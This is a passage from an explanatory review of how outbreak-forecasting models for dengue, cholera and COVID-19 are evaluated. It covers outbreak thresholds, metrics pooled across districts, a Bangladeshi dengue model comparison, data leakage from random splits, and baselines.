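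The overall recall is probably too high. The original data had only 77 outbreaks, against 8,504 non-outbreak rows. To give the model more examples, Campbell and colleagues created synthetic outbreaks by interpolating between real ones, bringing the total to 850, then split the data randomly into training and test sets. About nine in ten of the test outbreaks must therefore have been synthetic, and many would have resembled real outbreaks in the training set. When the researchers added enough synthetic outbreaks to match the number of non-outbreak rows, recall rose to 99.2%.

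Synthetic outbreaks may account for part of the model's success in the districts where it caught several outbreaks. Some of the climate readings also came from the month of the outbreak, so a health department could not have had them in advance. On the original data, a model that never predicted an outbreak would have been 99.1% accurate.

### Dengue in the Mekong Delta

Areed, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control*, forecast dengue one to three months ahead in 112 districts of southern Vietnam. They chose districts because Vietnam organises its mosquito control at that level. Their ensemble combines five models and gives each district a probability of an outbreak, which they scored under four kinds of outbreak definition:

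- more than two standard deviations above the district's average for the same calendar month over the previous five years, leaving out earlier outbreaks
- above the 95th percentile of the district's counts for that calendar month
- above the 97.5th percentile of counts simulated from a Poisson model
- above a fixed rate, with several versions from 20 to 300 monthly cases per 100,000 people

For 2012–2016, the ensemble had its best Brier score when outbreaks were defined by a fixed rate of 50 per 100,000, followed by the 95th percentile and then the two-standard-deviation rule. These scores are averages over all districts. They do not show which outbreaks are easiest to predict, because the definition affects how common outbreaks are, and that alone changes the Brier score.

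Areed and colleagues give district results only for the two-standard-deviation rule. Scores ranged from about 0.05 to 0.22, with the worst in the south-west near the Cambodian border and the best in the central delta. They suggest that the border districts were harder to forecast because their environment was more varied and their reporting less complete. Differences in how often outbreaks occur could produce the same pattern. A forecaster who knew only each district's long-run outbreak rate would score 0.05 where outbreaks occur in 5% of months and 0.22 where they occur in 33%. Comparing the model with that simple forecast in each district would separate the two explanations.

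The ensemble did less well in 2017–2022, the years that Areed and colleagues kept for the final test. With the 95th percentile as the threshold, its forecasts three months ahead were 69% accurate, compared with 58% for a reference model based on district averages and the season. The ensemble's accuracy was 77% in 2017 but 56% in 2022, when dengue surged after the pandemic.

If only about 5% of months had passed a 95th-percentile threshold, as the name suggests, a system that never issued an alert would have been about 95% accurate. The real share of months above the threshold was probably higher, since the delta had its highest monthly count on record in August 2022. But the ensemble would have been more accurate than that system only if outbreaks had occurred in more than 31% of district-months. The main article gives neither recall nor precision, so a district health officer can't tell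 whether the errors were mostly missed outbreaks or false alarms.

Areed and colleagues plan to trigger mosquito control automatically when a district's outbreak probability passes a set level, such as 80%. The ensemble's high probabilities were too high in the 2012–2016 data, so outbreaks would probably follow these alerts less often than predicted.

### Cholera in 403 Congolese health zones

Muslim and colleagues evaluated cholera forecasts for the Democratic Republic of the Congo using PR-AUC and precision among the top five zones. They trained their models on data up to October 2023 and tested them on the next 89 weeks. They included only zones with fewer than 50 cases in the current week. A zone counted as an event if a three-week period with at least 100 suspected cases began within the lead time of one, two, four or eight weeks.

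One model used past cases, population and the time of year. The other also used a reduced version of the Google place data from the Mexican dengue study. At a one-week lead, events made up 0.92% of zone-weeks, so a system that never raised an alert would have been more than 99% accurate.

| Lead time | PR-AUC, case history | PR-AUC, with place data | Precision in top five, case history | Precision in top five, with place data |
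|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.293 | 0.297 | 0.284 | 0.261 |
| 2 weeks | 0.299 | 0.286 | 0.301 | 0.313 |
| 4 weeks | 0.283 | 0.311 | 0.344 | 0.391 |
| 8 weeks | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.356 | 0.420 |

The place data clearly improved both the top-five measure and PR-AUC at four weeks. At eight weeks, the improvement was clear for the top five (p = 0.013) but less certain for PR-AUC (p = 0.064). At one and two weeks, one measure improved and the other worsened, and all the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

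In forecasts eight weeks ahead, the five-zone list contained an average of 2.10 events with the place data and 1.78 without. Over the 81 weeks for which Muslim and colleagues could check the forecasts, adding the place data raised hits from 144 to 170 out of 776 events, and recall from about 19% to 22%. One week ahead, it reduced hits from 125 to 115 out of 323. These figures don't show how many separate outbreaks the lists caught, because an outbreak eight weeks away is counted again the next week, when it is seven weeks away.

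The lists were more precise at eight weeks than at one. An eight-week forecast is correct if an outbreak begins in any of the eight weeks, which raised the share of events to 2.40%, so the higher precision doesn't mean that distant outbreaks are easier to predict. Five zones picked at random each week would have included an event about once every eight weeks, and both models did far better than that.

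The gains were largest in the 15 endemic zones, defined as those with cholera cases in at least half of the earlier weeks. Precision in the top five for these zones rose from 0.333 to 0.398 at eight weeks, but health departments already expect cholera there. In the 340 zones with sporadic cholera, PR-AUC at four weeks rose from 0.213 to 0.240, which fell just short of statistical significance. The remaining 48 zones had never reported a case before the test and had no events during it, so the study couldn't show whether either model can predict a zone's first outbreak.

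### How the threshold can decide the winner

A count forecast leads to a missed outbreak or a false alarm only if the alert threshold lies between the forecast and the real count. Capital had 1,000 cases. Model C's forecast of 850 misses an outbreak at any threshold from 850 to 999, while Model B's forecast of 990 misses one only at thresholds from 990 to 999. Model A's forecast of 1,150 causes a false alarm at thresholds from 1,000 to 1,149.

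Suppose the forecasts and case counts stayed the same, but the ministry declared an outbreak only in districts with more than 900 cases, perhaps because smaller outbreaks don't require outside help. Capital would then have the only outbreak. Models A and B would flag it and have perfect recall, precision and accuracy. Model C would miss it, so its recall would fall from 100% to zero, though its accuracy would still be 80%.

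Outbreak definitions vary between countries. *Sharing experiences* (2013) found a fairly consistent definition of a dengue outbreak in only six of ten countries. Brazil used more than 300 cases per 100,000 people at the local level, Sri Lanka used more than ten cases a week in a local area, and Colombia used two standard deviations above the five-year average. *Advancing outbreak detection* gives the epidemic threshold in the Philippines as two standard deviations above the average for the current year and the previous two.

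Brady, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Dengue disease outbreak definitions are implicitly variable*, applied 102 outbreak definitions to the same monthly counts from Brazil's 27 states. Two definitions could differ by as many as ten outbreaks over nine years, and by seven or eight months on when a particular outbreak began. Brady and colleagues conclude that researchers can't compare predictive models without a fixed definition that is relevant to the response.

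The outbreak threshold also affects how early a warning seems. In the Brazilian clinic data, warnings came before 48.5% of outbreaks when Santos-Silva and colleagues set the threshold at 100 cases per 100,000 people, and before 68.4% when they set it at 300. The warnings were the same, but a growing epidemic takes longer to reach the higher threshold.

A low threshold for defining an outbreak can make precision look better because more months count as outbreaks. *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* defines a high-risk month as one above the 75th percentile of a district's past counts. Its random forest had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.69, with false alarms in 24% of the months that were not high-risk. These figures imply that about 39% of the test months were high-risk. If only 5% had been high-risk, the same recall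 and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 0.15.

Researchers can test several thresholds to see whether a ranking of models holds. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) reports recall at a moderate threshold and a strict one, alongside MSE. But none of its measures counts false alarms, so a model that tends to forecast too high has an advantage on recall.

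A health department can also keep its definition of an outbreak and change the rule for raising an alert. If it raised an alert whenever a forecast passed 60% of the outbreak threshold, Model B would flag Capital, North and South with no false alarm in West, and its recall would rise from 25% to 75%. Model A would also reach 75%. With a probabilistic forecast, the department could instead raise an alert when the upper end of an interval passes the threshold. Model B's median for North was 120 cases, below the threshold of 150, but its 50% interval reached 160. Either rule would cause more false alarms in quieter months, so the department should choose the rule using earlier data and then test it on months not used to choose it.

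## Dengue in eleven districts of Bangladesh: one test, several rankings

*Tactical vs. strategic*, an August 2026 test of ten dengue models, contains most of the disagreements described so far. Three engineers at Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology assembled monthly case counts for 11 districts from January 2017 to December 2023. They tested the models on the last 16 months, starting in September 2022, with forecasts one to six months ahead.

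Two of the ten models work on one district at a time. SARIMAX is an autoregressive model with seasonal terms, and Prophet combines a long-term trend with an adjustment for each calendar month. The other eight were trained on all the districts together, using weather, population density and the mix of dengue virus types in circulation. They were a linear regression (MLR), support vector regression (SVR), three tree-based models, two versions of the LSTM network and a temporal fusion transformer (TFT), a neural network that also gives ranges for its forecasts. All ten predicted the logarithm of one plus the case count. The researchers converted the forecasts back to cases and replaced any negative result with zero.

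The test period included two epidemics. Cases in the 11 districts rose from 8,926 in September 2022 to 18,314 in October, and a larger wave reached 42,960 in August 2023. The researchers call these figures national totals, but DGHS's *Dengue Press Release* (2023), from the government's health directorate, lists 71,976 cases nationwide that August. Dhaka had 65.1% of all cases in the test. By September 28, 2023, Dhaka city had reported 81,887 cases that year, and Sylhet district had reported 540.

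In the table, recall and precision are for alerts one month ahead, and the other columns pool all six horizons.

| Model | Mean bias | RMSE | MAE | Districts where it had the lowest RMSE | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | −1,240 | 3,975 | 1,241 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| MLR | −1,265 | 4,083 | 1,267 | 3 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Attention LSTM | −1,275 | 4,084 | 1,275 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
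| Stacked LSTM | −1,269 | 4,099 | 1,270 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | −1,286 | 4,110 | 1,286 | 0 | 0 | – |
| CatBoost | −1,286 | 4,110 | 1,286 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Random forest | −1,286 | 4,111 | 1,287 | 0 | 0 | – |
| TFT | −1,287 | 4,111 | 1,287 | 0 | 0 | – |
| SVR | −1,287 | 4,112 | 1,287 | 0 | 0 | – |
| SARIMAX | +50 | 6,501 | 1,621 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Prophet has the lowest RMSE and MAE, and SARIMAX has the highest. But SARIMAX has by far the smallest mean bias, ranks first in the most districts, and is the only model with useful recall.

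### How many cases the models predicted

To turn the mean bias into a percentage, we need the mean number of reported cases. The main article doesn't give it, but we can work out a minimum from its tables. Since no forecast is below zero, a model's average underestimate can't be larger than the mean count. SVR was too low by 1,287.4 cases on average, so the districts must have averaged at least that many cases a month. Over 11 districts and 16 months, the total is at least about 226,600 cases.

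Official figures suggest that the true mean is not much higher. *Spatio-temporal patterns of dengue in Bangladesh during 2019 to 2023* (Hossain, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dhaka city had 63% of the country's 62,382 cases in 2022, or about 39,300. For 2023, *District-Level Dengue Early Warning Prediction System in Bangladesh Using Hybrid Explainable AI* (Shiddik, Toshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 113,233 cases in Dhaka district. It dates that number to September, but the number must be close to the annual total, because the whole country had only 79,598 cases that month, according to *Evolving epidemiology, clinical features, and genotyping of dengue outbreaks in Bangladesh, 2000–2024*. The two Dhaka figures add up to about 152,500 cases. If these were 65.1% of the total, the mean would be about 1,330. This is probably slightly too high, because the 2022 figure includes months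 before the test began.

By this calculation, SARIMAX's predicted total was just under 4% too high, while Prophet's was 93% to 96% too low. Averaged over the six horizons, Prophet predicted between 8,300 and 16,000 cases for the whole period. A ministry that ordered one test kit for each case Prophet predicted would have had enough for at most about one patient in fifteen.

The researchers recommend Prophet for predicting the size of epidemics two to six months ahead, because it had the lowest errors at those horizons. However, forecasting zero cases everywhere would give an MAE equal to the mean count. Prophet's MAE is only 4% to 7% lower than that, and SARIMAX's is higher.

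SARIMAX predicted the total well because its overshoots and undershoots almost cancelled, as Model A's did in the invented country. Its mean bias and MAE imply that the overshoots averaged 835 cases per forecast and the undershoots 786. Prophet resembles Model B, since nearly all its errors were undershoots. SARIMAX's errors may also have cancelled between horizons, with forecasts that were too low one month ahead and too high six months ahead. If so, its total would not have been accurate at any single horizon.

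### A quiet training period

The training data may explain why nine of the ten models forecast so few cases. In that data, a district's monthly count changed by an average of only 47 cases from one month to the next, a figure obtained by dividing any model's MAE by its MASE.

An average monthly change of 47 is surprisingly low for a period that should include the 2019 epidemic. *Correlation of Dengue and Meteorological Factors in Bangladesh* gives 52,636 as the country's highest monthly count up to January 2023. That month must have been in 2019, because the only other year up to then with so many cases was 2022, when the highest month, October, had 21,932. Dhaka city had 51% of the cases in 2019. If its share was similar in the peak month, the rise and fall in Dhaka alone would have added about 54,000 to the sum of monthly changes. With an average of 47, the sum for all 11 districts would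 be only about 33,000, even if the training data ran up to the start of the test.

Another dataset has a gap that would explain this. Shiddik and colleagues give 49,544 cases for the whole country in 2019, which is exactly the 101,354 reported by Hossain and colleagues minus the 51,810 in Dhaka city. If the 11-district data lack the same cases, the models' training data included no epidemic in Dhaka on anything like this scale.

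The quiet training period also inflates the scaled errors. MASE divides a model's test error by the training error of a baseline that repeats the latest count, and this baseline would have done much worse in the test period. Prophet's MASE of 26.5 therefore doesn't mean that the baseline would have been 26 times as accurate. Official national counts, with December 2023 inferred from the annual total, imply that the baseline's one-month error was about half the average count. The same relative error in the 11 districts would be about 650 cases, so Prophet's MAE was probably closer to twice the baseline's. The baseline's actual district-level error would be somewhat larger, because district errors partly cancel in national counts, but the baseline might still have beaten SARIMAX, which had the lowest one-month MAE of the ten models, at 953.

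### Dhaka's share of the squared error

Every district has the same number of test months, so the pooled MSE is the average of the district MSEs. Squaring Prophet's 11 district RMSEs, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 3,975, which matches the published pooled RMSE. The squares also show how much each district contributes to the pooled error.

| District | SARIMAX RMSE | Prophet RMSE | Share of Prophet's MSE | Model with the lowest RMSE |
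|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | 21,275 | 12,871 | 95.3% | Prophet |
| Chattogram | 2,346 | 1,692 | 1.6% | Prophet |
| Barishal | 2,063 | 1,515 | 1.3% | Stacked LSTM |
| Faridpur | 672 | 844 | 0.4% | SARIMAX |
| Khulna | 722 | 803 | 0.4% | SARIMAX |
| Rajshahi | 739 | 732 | 0.3% | MLR |
| Jessore | 455 | 569 | 0.2% | SARIMAX |
| Cox's Bazar | 478 | 533 | 0.2% | SARIMAX |
| Mymensingh | 567 | 495 | 0.1% | Stacked LSTM |
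| Bhola | 503 | 458 | 0.1% | MLR |
| Sylhet | 94 | 81 | 0.004% | MLR |

Dhaka accounts for 95.3% of Prophet's MSE and 97.4% of SARIMAX's. If Prophet's RMSE in Sylhet had been ten times as large, its pooled RMSE would have risen only from 3,975 to 3,982.

SARIMAX came last overall, with a pooled RMSE 64% higher than Prophet's, but in the median district the difference is only 10%. In Faridpur and Jessore, SARIMAX's RMSE is 20% lower than Prophet's, so a health officer there would have good reason to prefer it.

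Without Dhaka, the stacked LSTM would have the lowest pooled RMSE, at 898. MLR and Prophet would be effectively tied for second at 901, and SARIMAX would still be last at 1,109. Including Dhaka changes which model ranks first and greatly widens SARIMAX's gap, but SARIMAX's poor result also reflects large errors in Chattogram and Barishal.

Dhaka also has more weight in this test than in the country as a whole. The researchers treat the 11 districts as representative of Bangladesh because they are spread across it. But Dhaka city had only about 34% of the country's cases in 2023, according to Hossain and colleagues. Manikganj, which is not one of the 11, had the highest rate that year, with 8,200 cases per million people. *The 2023 fatal dengue outbreak in Bangladesh highlights a paradigm shift* reports that Dhaka city had more than half of all cases up to July, after which the epidemic grew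 faster elsewhere. The pooled RMSE is a poor measure of how well any model would have followed that spread.

### Alerts one month ahead

The researchers counted a district-month as an outbreak if cases reached the 90th percentile of the training counts. They calculated this threshold separately for each model, and it ranged from 80 cases for MLR to 197 for SARIMAX. The published recall and precision are consistent with the following numbers, assuming that each model made one forecast for each of the 176 district-months.

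| Model | Threshold | Outbreaks | Hits | Missed outbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX | 196.6 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 9 |
| Prophet | 124.2 | 92 | 12 | 80 | 1 |
| Attention LSTM | 94 | 97 | 12 | 85 | 0 |
| Stacked LSTM | 94 | 97 | 4 | 93 | 0 |
| MLR | 80 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The other five models caught no outbreaks at all.

The different thresholds make the comparison less exact, but they can't explain SARIMAX's lead. With MLR's threshold of 80, SARIMAX would still have caught at least 70 of the 100 outbreaks. With SARIMAX's higher threshold, Prophet would have raised at most its original 13 alerts, and its recall could not have exceeded 15%.

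Outbreaks were also unusually common. About half the district-months passed a threshold that only a tenth of the training data had reached. Flagging every district every month would therefore have given perfect recall and a precision of about 0.5. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SARIMAX was the only model that scored higher than constant alerts would have. It scored 0.85, while constant alerts would have scored 0.65 at SARIMAX's threshold. Prophet scored 0.23, compared with 0.69 for constant alerts at Prophet's threshold.

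MLR and Prophet could still be useful for alerts. They had ROC-AUCs of 0.91 and 0.87, so both usually ranked outbreak months above quiet ones, even though their forecasts rarely reached the threshold. As with Model B, lowering the alert level could catch more outbreaks. This would not help SVR, whose ROC-AUC of 0.23 is much worse than random guessing.

All these ROC-AUC figures may overstate how well the models would warn a particular district. Each threshold applies to every district, so 197 cases count as an outbreak in both Dhaka and Sylhet. A model can get much of the ranking right just by giving Dhaka higher scores, because Dhaka normally has far more dengue.

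TFT's ranges gave no useful warning either. Its 80% intervals contained none of the outbreak counts at any horizon, and only 17% to 24% of the counts in other months. One month ahead, the intervals in outbreak months averaged 1.8 cases wide, while the median forecast missed by about 2,440 cases. A planner who prepared for the upper end of the range would have been hardly better off than one who used the median. The researchers suggest that TFT had learned to predict low counts from training on normal periods.

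### Results that change with the grouping

SARIMAX ranks last in the pooled results because of its longer-range forecasts. One month ahead, it had the lowest RMSE (3,717) and the lowest MAE of all ten models. Its pooled RMSE of 6,501 implies an RMSE of about 6,900 over the other five horizons, assuming equal numbers of forecasts at each horizon. Prophet's RMSE stayed between 3,953 and 4,004 from two to six months ahead. The pooled ranking would mislead a department that sends out crews a month in advance.

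The researchers also calculated errors separately for normal and outbreak months. MLR had the lowest RMSE and MAE in both groups, but Prophet had the lowest when all months were pooled. This reversal would be impossible if both models had the same months in each group, because the pooled MSE (the square of RMSE) and MAE are weighted averages of the two groups' values.

The outbreak and normal groups contain different months for different models because the models' thresholds differ. A month with 100 cases is an outbreak for MLR, whose threshold is 80, but a normal month for Prophet, whose threshold is 124. Counting such months as outbreaks lowers MLR's average outbreak error, which is over 2,000 cases, because its forecasts for those months can be too low by at most about 100. It also lowers MLR's average error in normal months by removing some of the largest errors from that group.

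A rough correction reverses the ranking of MLR and Prophet in outbreak months. MLR's published MAE was 2,245 cases, compared with 2,378 for Prophet. One month ahead, MLR's outbreak group had eight more district-months than Prophet's. Removing eight errors of about 100 cases each would raise MLR's average to about 2,430, above Prophet's. This assumes that the groups differed by the same amount at every horizon.

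In normal months, SARIMAX had an MAE of 275 cases, although by definition none of those months had more than 196. Many of its forecasts must have been far too high, so a department using it to forecast several months ahead could expect false alarms. Its good precision one month ahead doesn't mean those longer forecasts are precise.

### How firm the rankings are

Prophet's lead is small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers tested its errors against those of the two LSTMs, XGBoost and TFT, but not MLR or SARIMAX. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences in squared error at any horizon. The differences in absolute error were significant only one month ahead (p = 0.018 for each model). With 16 test months, and 65.2% of the cases falling between July and October 2023, even a real difference would be hard to detect.

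Changing a model's settings could matter more than choosing a different model. A simpler SARIMAX without the seasonal terms had a pooled RMSE of 4,178, compared with 6,501 for the original. It would still rank last, but its error would be less than 2% above the next-worst model's, rather than 58% above. The researchers suggest that fixed seasonal terms work badly when epidemics come at different times each year. Hossain and colleagues report that the 2022 epidemic peaked in October and the 2023 one came earlier.

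Removing the data on virus types also improved the attention LSTM, lowering its RMSE to 3,933 and its MAE to 1,189, both better than Prophet's. Those data had only one value a year for the whole country, so they could not show when or where a new type was spreading. But the researchers tested these variants on the same months as the main models, so choosing the best one from those results would overstate its accuracy.

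One test window is weak evidence for any of these rankings. In *Climate‐Driven Advanced Machine Learning Approach for Dengue Incidence Forecasting in Bangladesh*, a SARIMAX model that used climate data had the lowest test RMSE, while XGBoost and an LSTM fitted the training data almost perfectly but did much worse on new data. Shiddik and colleagues trained monthly alert models on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 2024, in all 64 districts. Their best model had a recall of 0.88. They defined outbreaks differently, so this can't be compared directly with SARIMAX's 0.82, but their training data included the 2023 epidemic.

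## Held-out tests and simple baselines

The Bangladeshi researchers tested their models on the 16 months after the training data ended. Other developers pick test rows at random from the whole table, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it will be in use.

### How a random split leaks information

Suppose a developer has several years of weekly counts for the invented country's five districts and sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing, including North's count for week 20. The training data have a 96% chance of including North's count for week 19 or 21, and a 99.8% chance of including the week 20 count for at least one other district. Case counts usually change gradually, and neighbouring districts often have outbreaks together, so a flexible model can estimate the missing count from the rows around it. A health department making a real forecast for week 20 has none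 of the counts for week 20 or 21.

Sliding windows can put test answers among the training inputs. If the inputs for each row are the four previous counts, North's count for week 20 is an input in the rows for weeks 21 to 24, and most of those rows are in the training data. *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting with graph-based transformer* avoids this by dividing the dates into training, validation and test periods before cutting 14-day windows within each period.

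In *Space-Distributed Traffic-Enhanced LSTM-Based Machine Learning Model for COVID-19 Incidence Forecasting*, Muñoz-Organero (2022) measured how much the choice of training and test split affects results. He used two neural networks to forecast COVID-19 incidence in Madrid's districts one week ahead. One used only past incidence, and the other also used road traffic between adjacent districts. He scaled each district's incidence from 0 to 1 and tested both networks in three ways.

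| Held-out data | MSE with traffic | MSE without traffic | MAPE with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenths of the data | 0.00037 | 0.00162 | 25% |
| One district at a time | 0.00089 | 0.00535 | 31% |
| The fifth wave, in all districts | 0.00193 | 0.00464 | 36% |

The traffic model's MSE was 5.2 times as high on the fifth wave as on random rows, so its typical error (RMSE) was 2.3 times as large. The random split also exaggerated the benefit of traffic data. Adding traffic data cut the MSE by a factor of 4.4 on random rows but only 2.4 on the fifth wave.

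The fifth wave may have been harder to predict than the others, which would explain part of the gap. But even the wave test was easier than a real forecast, because its training data included the later sixth wave. Muñoz-Organero had also used random splits to choose among 49 network sizes, which gave the random-split score a further advantage.

The leak is easier to see in *RainCheck* (2026), which forecasts daily rainfall in Bangladesh. A random forest that used only the station and the date had an *R*² of 0.19 with a random split, 0.08 on later years and −0.01 at stations absent from the training data. To show where the extra accuracy could come from, the researchers gave another model the average rainfall at all other stations on the day it was predicting. With this information, *R*² on later years rose from 0.08 to 0.37. A random split gives a model some of the same information through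 training rows from other stations on that day.

A chronological test may also train the model on fewer rows, which can lower accuracy. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates this effect from leakage by comparing each chronological test with a random one of the same size. The two tests agreed on currency data, where past prices do little to predict future ones. Epidemics are much more predictable from one week to the next, so a random split can leak more information. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024), leakage can inflate accuracy far more when an unexpected shock occurs. A model tested on random rows from a new epidemic has already trained on other rows from it.

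### Testing on later data

In a chronological split, the developer chooses a cut-off date and puts all later rows from every district in the test set. Some forecasts also need a gap between training and testing. In *Early detection of COVID-19 outbreaks using human mobility data*, Guan, Dery and colleagues (2021) forecast the average number of new cases over the following seven days in districts of Israel. They ended the training period on October 24, 2020, and began testing on November 1. Without the gap, a training row for October 30 would have included cases from the first week of November, which were part of the test.

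The general rule is that the outcome of every training row must be known by the time of the first test forecast:

last training origin = first test origin − horizon

For forecasts six months ahead, a test that starts at the end of January can use training rows with origins up to the end of the previous July.

A single cut-off date gives only one test period, so rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from many dates. *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025) did this for Florida's 2022 and 2023 dengue seasons. Each week, the researchers fitted the model to the data available up to that week, forecast the next four weeks, and later compared the forecasts with the reported counts. The weekly scores can show whether a model did well all year or only in the quiet months.

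Refitting a large model every week can take a lot of computation. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that a developer can instead keep the trained model fixed and move only the forecast origin. This is a fair test of the model if the health department using it will not retrain it either.

*Geographic expansion, not viral intensification, leads to human dengue outbreaks in Mexico* held out 2022 and 2023 for testing, but the inputs for each test row included earlier observed counts, including counts from the test years themselves. The scores therefore don't show how accurate a forecast of both years made at the end of 2021 would have been.

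### Holding out whole districts

A developer can test a model meant for a city with no dengue records by holding out each district in turn and training on the others. But if the training data cover the same weeks, they still contain the same epidemic in neighbouring districts. In Madrid, the traffic model's error was less than half as large for a held-out district as for a held-out wave. Muñoz-Organero concluded that different districts were more alike during the same wave than different waves were in the same district.

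A test of forecasts for a new place in a future season must use places and periods that were both left out of training. *Comparing watershed-based spatial units and administrative boundaries for malaria prediction* tested malaria models for the Peruvian Amazon this way. The researchers trained on some districts up to 2014 and tested on other districts from 2015 to 2018. They also ran a test that split the data only by year. *Interactions between climate change, urban infrastructure and mobility are driving dengue emergence*, a study of Vietnam, also recommends holding out blocks of space or time for diseases that cluster geographically.

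| Held-out rows | What the score is suitable for judging |
|---|---|
| Random rows | Filling gaps in past records, as in the Kenyan malaria study |
| All districts after one date | Forecasts for districts with their own past data, in one later period |
| All districts, from many successive origins | The same forecasts over several seasons |
| Whole districts, on the same dates | Estimates for a district without data while its neighbours are reporting |
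| Whole districts, on later dates | Forecasts for a new place in a future season |

In the Israeli study, Guan and colleagues randomly assigned seven districts to a validation set and seven to a test set. They used the validation districts to choose among 54 combinations of inputs, such as recent cases and movement measured from mobile phones, and reported the accuracy of the chosen combination in the test districts. However, they fitted a separate model to each test district's own past data, so the test shows whether the same inputs work in other districts, but not whether an already trained model works in a new one.

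They also chose the inputs that gave the most accurate forecasts for November and December, the same months as the final test. A health department forecasting in October could not have done this because it would not yet have had the data. The test districts were new, but the epidemic rose and fell in most of the country at once, so its course in those months had already influenced the choice of inputs.

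The main result was a single RMSE of 4.8 daily cases per 100,000 people, averaged over the seven test districts. The RMSE was 6.8 in the validation districts, but those districts also had more cases. As a percentage of the average number of cases in each group over the whole study, the two errors are nearly the same, at 26% and 27%.

An RMSE of 4.8 could mean that all seven districts had similar errors, or that six had an RMSE of 3 and the seventh had 10.4. Guan and colleagues plotted the forecasts for each district but did not report each district's error. They had also excluded two districts before the test, one because it was small and the other because its cases followed a pattern seen nowhere else. The district with the unusual pattern might well have been the hardest to forecast.

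They also divided severity into five tiers. The model caught 38 of the 57 district-days in the most severe tier, with only three false alarms, and put the other 19 one tier too low. Those 19 could be scattered over several districts or could be almost three weeks of low forecasts in a single district.

### Leaks that a good split does not prevent

Developers often rescale counts before training, as Muñoz-Organero did. Suppose North's highest count is 100 in the training years and 200 in the test years. If the developer scales all the years together, the highest training value becomes 0.5, which reveals that a peak twice as high is coming. *bioLeak* (2026) describes this kind of leak, in which preprocessing uses information from future observations. Developers can prevent it by calculating the scale from the training years alone and letting test values go above 1.

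Using all the data, including the test years, to choose a model's inputs causes a similar problem. If a developer checks 200 weather variables that have nothing to do with dengue, about ten will show a statistically significant correlation with case counts at the 5% level. If the check included the test years, those ten will appear to predict the test counts too. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* finds that this leak grows with the number of variables.

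Some inputs, like the same-month climate readings in the Indian cholera study, are not available when the forecast is made. If a health department would have to use rainfall forecasts instead, the test should use the ones issued at the time.

Tuning a model on the test set also makes it look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 15 equally good settings, and luck changes the measured error of each by about 10%. On average, the lowest of the 15 measured errors will be about 17% below the true error. Choosing the setting on a separate validation period avoids this, as long as the developer uses the test period only once.

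The test data for a pretrained time-series model may have been in its original training collection, and the forecaster may not be able to check. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 such models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train any of them. Even a dataset absent from the training collection may not be a clean test. A model trained on German share prices from early 2020 has information about the COVID-19 crash that helps it "forecast" American share prices for the same months. Similarly, a model trained on one country's COVID-19 cases could have an advantage in forecasting a neighbour's.

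Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared forecasts from Amazon's Chronos for American rain gauges that were in its training data with forecasts for similar gauges that were not. The gauges in the training data were, if anything, harder to forecast. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, they estimated that any advantage from being in the training data was at most about 5% of the model's error score.

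They also deliberately added copies of series to the training data of several models. Forecasts for a copied series became detectably better only after 8 to 80 repetitions, depending on the model, and one model showed no effect after 320. They estimated that Chronos had been trained on each day of the rain records only about once. Models may have been trained on well-known epidemic data more often, since datasets are often copied and renamed across public collections. Leakage could therefore explain part of the lead that pretrained models had in the comparison of 40 outbreak datasets, although these results give no reason to think that the effect was large.

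Testing on data recorded after the model's release rules out direct leakage, but recent years may be easier or harder to forecast than earlier ones. The newer rain data were easier to forecast, and the gap was about twice as large as the difference Yang and colleagues were trying to measure.

### Sri Lanka's unusual year

In *An explainable covariate compartmental model for predicting the spatio-temporal patterns of dengue*, Liu, Fransson and colleagues (2025) trained two models on weekly dengue cases in Sri Lanka from 2011 to 2018 and tested them on 2019. One was an ordinary LSTM, and the other was a hybrid in which an LSTM estimated the infection rate and a mechanistic model tracked how many people were still susceptible.

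The hybrid had an MAE of 491 cases, compared with 527 for the LSTM. Liu and colleagues multiplied the reported counts by 11 to allow for unreported infections, so these errors correspond to about 45 and 48 reported cases per district per week. The MAPE was 75% for the hybrid and 116% for the LSTM. By this measure, the LSTM did worse than a constant forecast of zero cases, which would have had a MAPE of 100%.

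The 2019 outbreak came mainly from northern districts, which had not happened in earlier years. It also surged after week 36, which had happened only once in the training data. Neither model was reliable after week 40, possibly because the outbreak was unusual or because week 40 is far from the end of the training data. A rolling-origin test with a new forecast each month would have helped separate the two explanations.

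A map of the hybrid's errors shows larger ones in populous districts such as Colombo. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because higher counts are more variable. The map shows errors in numbers of cases, so it partly reflects population. It also has 16 areas rather than 25 districts, because Liu and colleagues merged some districts that had few people or cases. Four northern districts became one area, where their errors could cancel out, so a health officer in one of them can't tell from the map how well the model forecast the unusual outbreak there.

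The true accuracy was probably lower than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues chose how many weeks to lag the temperature, rainfall and vegetation data by comparing errors on a validation set, which appears to be the same 2019 data. The forecasts also seem to use the weather observed during 2019, which nobody knew at the end of 2018. Liu and colleagues say the models need further validation before anyone uses them for early warning.

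### Skill and win rate

An error figure means little without the same figure for a simple baseline. On the rain-gauge data, one version of Chronos had an average MASE of 0.64, and Yang and colleagues found that forecasting no rain every day gave the same score to four decimal places. About 73% of the days were dry. Without that comparison, the Chronos score would look good because it is below 1.

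Skill measures the improvement over the baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

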